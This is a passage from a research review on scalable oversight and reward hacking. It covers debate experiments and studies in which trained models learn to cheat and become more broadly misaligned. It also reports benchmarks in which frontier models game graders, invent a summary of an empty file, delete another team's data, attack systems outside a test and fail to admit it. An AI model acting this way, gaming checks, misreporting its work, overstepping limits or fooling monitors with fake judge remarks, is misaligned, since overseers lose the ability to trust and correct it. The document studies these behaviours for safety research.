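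| McKinney and colleagues | Saw too little of the situations new agents meet | A formula based on the true reward |
| Gao and colleagues, varying data | Saw too few comparisons | The gold reward model |
| Gao and colleagues, varying size | Too limited to reproduce the gold model's judgement | The gold reward model |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Could not judge in the time allowed | Reward models based on human judgements |
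| Wen and colleagues, programming | Could not judge, and tested too little | Two automatic tests |
| Williams and colleagues, booking | Could not see the tool's error | A language model playing the user |

Wen and colleagues used people for the final measurement in both tasks, so their study provides the strongest evidence here about human raters. It is also the study in which it is hardest to tell whether raters were unable to judge the outputs or lacked the time to do so.

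### Critics and debates

If an evaluator can't judge a stronger system's work, another AI might help. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

Early positive results for debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. A debater could then help the judge, and win, by quoting the crucial passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. They tested that harder case with code and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

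They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant |
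| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With only five pairings, this explanation is a promising hypothesis. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, the error that does most harm in training because it rewards bad work. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

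A weak judge may do better with a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but hurt two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Two consultants who share a mistake could also agree on it, leaving the judge with no sign of the error.

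Results for human judges are encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, who chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among those who then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

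The debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would score, so some of its gain may have come from people abandoning a false belief without becoming sure of the true one. More than four in ten still ended up wrong. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

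Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped human judges. In one version of the experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so a persuasive argument for the false statement could change more correct answers to wrong ones than it could with the human judges.

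None of these three studies trained the debaters to win, so they can't show whether debate withstands optimisation pressure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

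Without a critic, the model quickly learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while both its accuracy and the judge's fell. It began inserting comments written to look like the judge's remarks, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two results, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

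The critic was also optimising against the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance with a cap of up to 150 words, though a cap may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think a critic will fool the judge unless developers restrict it. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the first player reply largely made up for the weaker judge, but that player started writing in capital letters and making accusations. In a similar 2026 experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

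Mathematics is a favourable test because an honest critic can point to a definite mistake. On questions of judgement or taste, a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against. The gap between the two Gemini models was also small, since Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games, but all four became less successful as the overseen system became stronger.

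## Experiments on how learned cheating generalises in language models

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge, it learned to insert fake remarks from the judge because they earned reward. Training on a flawed score may also change how a language model behaves on other tasks, where the trick earns no reward. Specification gaming during training would then cause brittle generalisation later, linking the two failures in practice as well as in theory.

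In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, beginning with flattery. The model occasionally went on to tamper with its own reward, although none of the training tasks had involved this.

### Misconduct outside the training tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known positive result since then in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. A program could pass the tests for these tasks without solving the problem, for instance by exiting with a success code before any test had run.

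Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model tries it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two ways in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of the tricks. They explained the tricks in the prompt, or they trained the model beforehand on synthetic documents, which were invented news articles, blog posts and research papers about the tricks.

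Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, a term from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers on other subjects.

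A model changes in many ways during reinforcement learning, so something other than the cheating could have caused the misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and described ways to cheat in the prompt. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores had risen as the cheating began. Scores did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes. Since the researchers chose which models were trained with the loopholes, this is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the rise in misalignment in this model.

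The misalignment score combines ratings by an automated auditor with results from two staged scenarios. In one, the model is a trading assistant that can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, after which the firm would expand its AI trading. In the other, it can use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a monitor that detects misaligned AI.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results from four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. With the tricks described in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. With documents alone, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. The table gives results for some of the runs in which models cheated, including the most misaligned runs from the prompted setting.

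| Model | Source of the tricks | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
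| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

The misconduct was narrower than the averages suggest. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, framing a colleague accounted for about five sixths of the total score, and two of the six tests contributed nothing. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers ran the same training with the tricks disabled, so cheating explains only part of its score. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in the prompted setting. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, it learned to cheat but its misalignment score fell.

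The documents also raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own model. Researchers who measure only the finished model could therefore attribute misalignment to the cheating when the documents caused it.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that learned cheating had a smaller effect on other behaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 20B on coding environments with loopholes. Its cheating rate on one set of new problems rose from 3% to 38%, but egregious emergent misalignment stayed near zero. The rate of harmful actions rose slightly in a separate test. One version of the model also lied more often after the training, but the cheating may not be the cause, because that version also lied more after training on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately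 made exploitable.

The experiments can't isolate why the GPT-OSS models and Llama-3.3-70B behaved differently, because the tasks, training methods and tests differed too. OpenAI's earlier safety training may have protected the GPT-OSS models, but Llama-3.3-70B was also a finished chat model and still became misaligned.

### Why cheating might spread

A model may associate cheating with bad behaviour in general because the two often appear together in its training data. Rewarding cheating would then strengthen other bad behaviour too. Prompts that describe cheating as acceptable during training can prevent this, which fits the explanation.

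Before Llama learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny tried to change what it associated with cheating by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses. The model then expressed this view in conversation, defended it in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for those models.

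In another test, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions not usually connected with it, and models that then learned to cheat adopted those positions. So documents can influence what else a model picks up when it learns to cheat, but they apparently add new associations more easily than they remove old ones. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents about helpful hacking strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

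### Cheating on new tasks

Models can also learn to cheat on new problems without any wider change in character. Khursheed and colleagues found that the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on problems outside the training set. The tests for these problems contradict the task, so a model can pass them only by cheating or special-casing. On a similar set built from real software projects, the rate rose only slightly.

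*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that models that had learned to cheat in a toy task went on to cheat on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and did so less often on harder problems from LeetCode. The lower rate may mean only that harder problems are also harder to cheat on, so it isn't clear evidence of restraint.

Learning to cheat can change a model's abilities, its inclinations, or both. To help separate these effects, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models used the unfamiliar exploits significantly more often only when asked to hack, which suggests a gain in skill. GPT-OSS models used them significantly more often whether or not they were asked.

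Before the coding training, Khursheed and colleagues also trained some copies of GPT-OSS 20B on a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat at coding, but on short text tasks they cheated about half as often as the copy without the earlier training. The coding reward had overridden the rule mainly in situations that resembled the coding tasks.

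Coding is a convenient subject for these experiments, but the problem is wider. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the instructions don't mention. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a model could gain reward by:

- behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests;
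- copying text to raise an automatic quality score;
- changing an exposed field that held its score;
- overstating its confidence that its own answers were correct.

Models often found the loopholes. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that measure would have missed the cheating. The learned strategies transferred to other games in what the researchers call "structured but limited" ways. Student models trained on a cheating model's outputs also learned the strategies. In several cases, a strategy was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it from a teacher. Because the researchers built the loopholes into the games, the results show what can happen when a loophole exists, but not how many real training tasks have one.

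### Predicting the evaluator before cheating

If cheating spreads because training has taught the model something more general, that lesson might be detectable before the cheating becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such a lesson in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. They trained the model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete test suite with three loopholes, which they did not tell it about. A complete test suite measured the intended objective but did not affect the reward.

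Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other AI models graded the answers. The model's ability to answer each of the three questions passed a set threshold well before cheating became frequent.

| What the model did | Training step |
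|---|---|
| Assessed whether solutions were correct | 27 |
| Predicted what the evaluator would accept | 47 |
| Explained how to exploit the evaluator | 103 |
| Cheated in at least a quarter of its attempts | 164 |

The share of programs passing the flawed tests eventually reached 86%, but the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. This is another example of optimisation helping at first and then doing harm.

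The order of the stages isn't very surprising, because a model can hardly explain how to fool an evaluator without some idea of what the evaluator accepts. The forecasts are more informative. Beigi and colleagues looked at checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) that cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts. Twenty steps later, those that had done best on all three questions were cheating 37% of the time, compared with only 5% for those that had done worst. A developer who counted only cheating would have thought these checkpoints equally safe.

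At step 180, with cheating at 40%, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a correct reward. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's answers about the evaluator hardly changed. When the flawed reward returned, cheating took 22 steps to climb back to 25%, compared with 164 steps the first time. The correct reward had reduced cheating without removing what the model had learned about the evaluator. That information isn't bad in itself, since a programmer needs much of it to write better tests.

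In other copies of the model, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, leaving a different one open each time. Sixty steps later, the copies were using the remaining trick in 61%, 54% and 49% of attempts. In the original training, the combined rate for all three tricks had levelled off at around 65%. The three separate rates add up to far more than that, so closing some loopholes must have pushed the model towards whichever was left. This is the displacement that Wang and Huang predicted, although here one form of gaming replaced another.

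The evidence linking these abilities to wider misalignment is weaker. Beigi and colleagues gave each checkpoint the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment. Scores on the questions about the evaluator accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers, but both rose during training, and almost any steadily rising measure would show a similar correlation. The ability to exploit the evaluator appeared about 45 steps earlier, which makes it useful as a warning but doesn't show that it was the cause. In a more direct test, the researchers suppressed the patterns of network activity associated with the three abilities. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points and general coding accuracy barely changed, though the model also failed more often in ordinary ways. This supports the view that the abilities help cause cheating, but doesn't establish whether they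 also contribute to wider misalignment.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that can predict its evaluator may still care mainly about the user, but a reward-seeking model sides with the evaluator when the two disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, developed a way to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

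Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the user's preference. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They chose a harmless feature of Python code, such as whether a program builds a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
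2. They generated about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which another party, such as users, prefers loops.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

With $f$ for the feature, $\neg f$ for its opposite, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the grader gap is

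$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses $f$. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the copies followed the users instead, the figures would be reversed and the gap would be −50. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

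The second party is necessary because a model may assume that the party it is trained to please shares someone else's preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and started using comprehensions. A model might similarly assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Setting the two parties in opposition removes that explanation.

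To compare different tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move further in that direction.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that this version had still moved towards users compared with the original model.

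Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two further models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the GPT-OSS 120B version, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already judged that the training had affected Kimi less. The documents never mentioned the exploits that these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than those exploits. However, Redwood deliberately trained them to cheat, and ordinary training may have a smaller effect.

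### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to a real training run. They took four checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three code features, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

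Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about a broken promise, but the evidence was mixed on a task about ethical dilemmas and on one using realistic programming exercises.

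The choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model can finish its work only with a restricted tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They gave the other copy documents saying that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

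| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, after which it nearly always kept the promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets of documents was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

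These results bear on Turner's expectation that agents probably won't mainly optimise their reward. Late in this run, the model's beliefs about the grader strongly influenced its behaviour, even when its developers wanted something else. However, the method compares only a few parties, so it can't show that reward was the model's main aim.

The trend also comes from one run of one model. Højmark and colleagues had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked, so a zero result on another model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents were poor. Training on the documents might also have changed the copies in unintended ways, although the same unintended change in all four checkpoints would not easily explain a rising trend.

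### The grader as a misleading cue

A shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), compares reward-seeking to CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training and the agent learned to go right. In a language model's training, doing what the developers want usually earns the grader's approval, so a model can learn to pursue either. The documents separate these two goals, as moving the coin separated reaching it from going right.

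The remedy for the CoinRun failure does not carry over to reward-seeking. Moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced the failure, because those levels reliably rewarded only an agent that sought the coin. Developers can't separate the grader from the reward in the same way, since the grader assigns it. If the grader and the developers disagree about a task, training rewards the model that follows the grader. If they agree, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model receive the same reward. A reward-seeker receives less only when it misjudges the grader, and more training tends to correct that mistake.

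The same tendency can therefore lead to specification gaming when the grader is flawed and to a form of goal misgeneralisation when the grader is correct. In the second case, the tendency does no harm in training, but the model may behave badly once nobody is grading it. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than the resemblance between the CoastRunners boat and the CoinRun agent, which came from separate experiments.

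### Reward-seeking without much cheating

Reward-seeking and reward hacking don't always occur together. A model may learn a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests as skipped, without learning to seek reward in general. A model that does seek reward may still behave well if it predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour.

The o3 run seems to be an example of reward-seeking with little successful cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on an OpenAI research blog, reports that over the same stage of training, the model increasingly speculated in its written reasoning about how its work would be scored and whether anyone was watching. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet the rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments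 stayed very low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used and found no misaligned behaviour, whereas some of the cheating experiments had produced broadly malicious models.

In the test about falsifying reports, later training reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 95.2% at the last checkpoint before safety training to 0.7% in the released o3. The rate of reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake, or had learned what graders want in such cases and stopped writing about graders.

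## Behavioural tests of finished frontier models

The training experiments show how a language model can learn to cheat. To measure how often released models cheat, researchers give them tasks that contain a loophole and count how many times they exploit it. The model's weights stay fixed during these tests, so the only reward for cheating is a score that the model knows or guesses someone will calculate. Published rates for frontier models (the most capable available at the time) range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the test.

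### Two figures from 2025

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, published some of the first rates of cheating by frontier models in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on a set of machine-learning tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. On the machine-learning tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program. Its methods of cheating included searching the running program for the grader's stored answer and replacing parts of the scoring code.

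ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published later that year, makes cheating easier to identify. They altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by departing from the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in a version built from real software projects. This rate applies to impossible tasks, which a model should rarely meet in ordinary work.

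### Eight settings

Both of those tests involve programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which need no code, to test whether models also game other kinds of tasks.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link to a ratings page from rude customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a rival Slack assistant |
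| Sales | Reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer after learning that the grader gives it the most points |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that earns a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Programming, easy | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
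| Programming, hard | The same, with harder problems |

In the data-entry setting, the model works at a command line and has to summarise three articles, each in its own text file, but one file is empty. The model is told in the prompt that a program called reward.py will check its work, and it can read that program. The program checks only for three entries, each with the right file name and 200 to 500 characters of text. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read reward.py, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

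The model could have passed without lying, because a 200-character note explaining that the file was empty would have satisfied reward.py. The researchers would not have counted such a note as gaming, so the setting is a fairly clean test of honesty.

The sales setting is a less clean test. The model plays a salesman who is $45,000 short of his quota on the last day of the quarter. His emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000, and four tempting invalid ones. One customer will sign today for a 21% discount, one wants a product that the company is about to discontinue, one asks for a colleague to get the credit, and one is still waiting for the chief executive's approval. Recording the discounted sale, worth $33,600, along with the valid one is enough to reach the quota.

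The prompt describes the quota as the model's "top priority", but contains only an instruction to "avoid" discounts over 10%. This could reasonably be read to mean that the employer would accept a larger discount. When the researchers replaced the soft wording with flat prohibitions, gaming in this setting fell almost to zero, so some of the original gaming was probably a response to unclear instructions, though it is harder to excuse recording a colleague's sale as one's own. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may contain ambiguities, but argue that the right behaviour can't have been too obscure, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming.

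### Which models gamed, and what made it more likely

Every frontier model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Average rates were highest in the easy programming problems, the sales setting and the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score. All of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the companies' current products.

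Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reinforcement learning for reasoning. One pair was DeepSeek V3 and R1. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. If a model gamed in 10% of runs before this training, increases of that size would take it to between 13.2% and 27%.

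Gaming rose least between two OLMo models, the earlier of which had already been trained on other models' written reasoning. On average across the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the programming and data-entry settings, but by only 43% in the other five. The training was largely in mathematics and programming, so the models may have learned to game similar tasks, as in the experiments on learned cheating. Part of the rise occurred because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat at it. Without access to the companies' training runs, the researchers couldn't tell whether training had rewarded particular exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

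Letting a finished model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all, which is hard to explain if gaming is simply a result of more reasoning.

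Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate of exploitation in all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The improvement was small on the programming problems. This remedy would be hard for developers to use in a real product because they would have to know the exploit in advance.

The researchers also tried giving models a way out of impossible tasks. In the data-entry setting, they told models to skip any task they couldn't do, and gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Across the data-entry and programming settings combined, the way out greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but for the others it made no difference or slightly increased gaming.

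### Gray Swan's tracker

The widest public comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

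| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

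The order near the top of the table is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a few different outcomes could have moved it several places. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one scenario, which an engineer could design around, or spread across all of them, which an engineer could not. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario.

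Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they can't end up in training data, and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Cheating on security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests it was already running for another purpose. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what the model may attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model in the analysis sometimes tried. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer.

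One task was impossible because of a setup error. The model persisted to the point of running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

News coverage in July 2026 made the models sound more dishonest than AISI did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI tested five models and that most "would not admit it when asked". According to AISI, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and called it wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge an action, they often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, in which case they were unreliable but not lying.

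The models' written reasoning was not much more help, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating. More capable models from the same developer did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than raw ability. AISI tested so few models that it could easily have missed a modest trend in either direction.

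### What counts as cheating

AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count only actions that score highly. A clumsy attempt to break into the grader would therefore add to AISI's rate but not to theirs. Gray Swan's example of the deleted file would not count in ImpossibleBench, which measures only whether a model passes contradictory tests.

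To detect cheating, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) holds back about 30% of the tests for each programming problem without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just list the expected answers, or it may have an ordinary bug, so *EvilGenie* also uses AI judges and checks for edits to the test files.

AI judges also make mistakes, and these matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches 80% of the cheating but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. The judge then flags 8 real cases and about 20 false ones, for a measured rate of 2.8%. If the model cheated in 60% of runs, the measured rate would be about 49%. Such errors overstate low rates and understate high ones. AISI revised its own AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and treats its results as a lower bound because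 the monitor can still miss cases.

Long records are especially hard to check. HackBench, a test from Meta, contains 169 records of AI agents doing research. The records are typically more than a million characters long, and usually only one command in each is a cheat. Yang (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the best AI model scored 64.88 out of 100 at finding the exact command, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Most scored below 53. Finding the command is harder than saying whether a record contains any cheating, so these scores probably understate the accuracy of the monitors used to measure cheating rates. About three quarters of the cases were artificial, made by inserting a cheat into an ordinary record.

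Researchers can avoid relying on judges by planting loopholes in the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds flaws whose use a program can detect to an existing set of command-line tasks. However, an agent can find other flaws, which the program doesn't check for.

### How tempting the loophole is

Models from the same developer can have very different cheating rates on different tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The lowest reward hacking rate was 0%, for a Claude model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. These were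 different Claude models, so the contrast isn't entirely due to the tasks. METR's two rates for o3 are a better comparison because they come from the same model, which cheated about 43 times as often on the tasks where it could read the whole scoring program.

Another reason impossible tasks tempt models to cheat is that an honest model has to accept failure. When a task is difficult but possible, a more capable model may cheat less because it can do the work. A falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks can therefore mean that models have become more skilled, even if they would still cheat as often when stuck.

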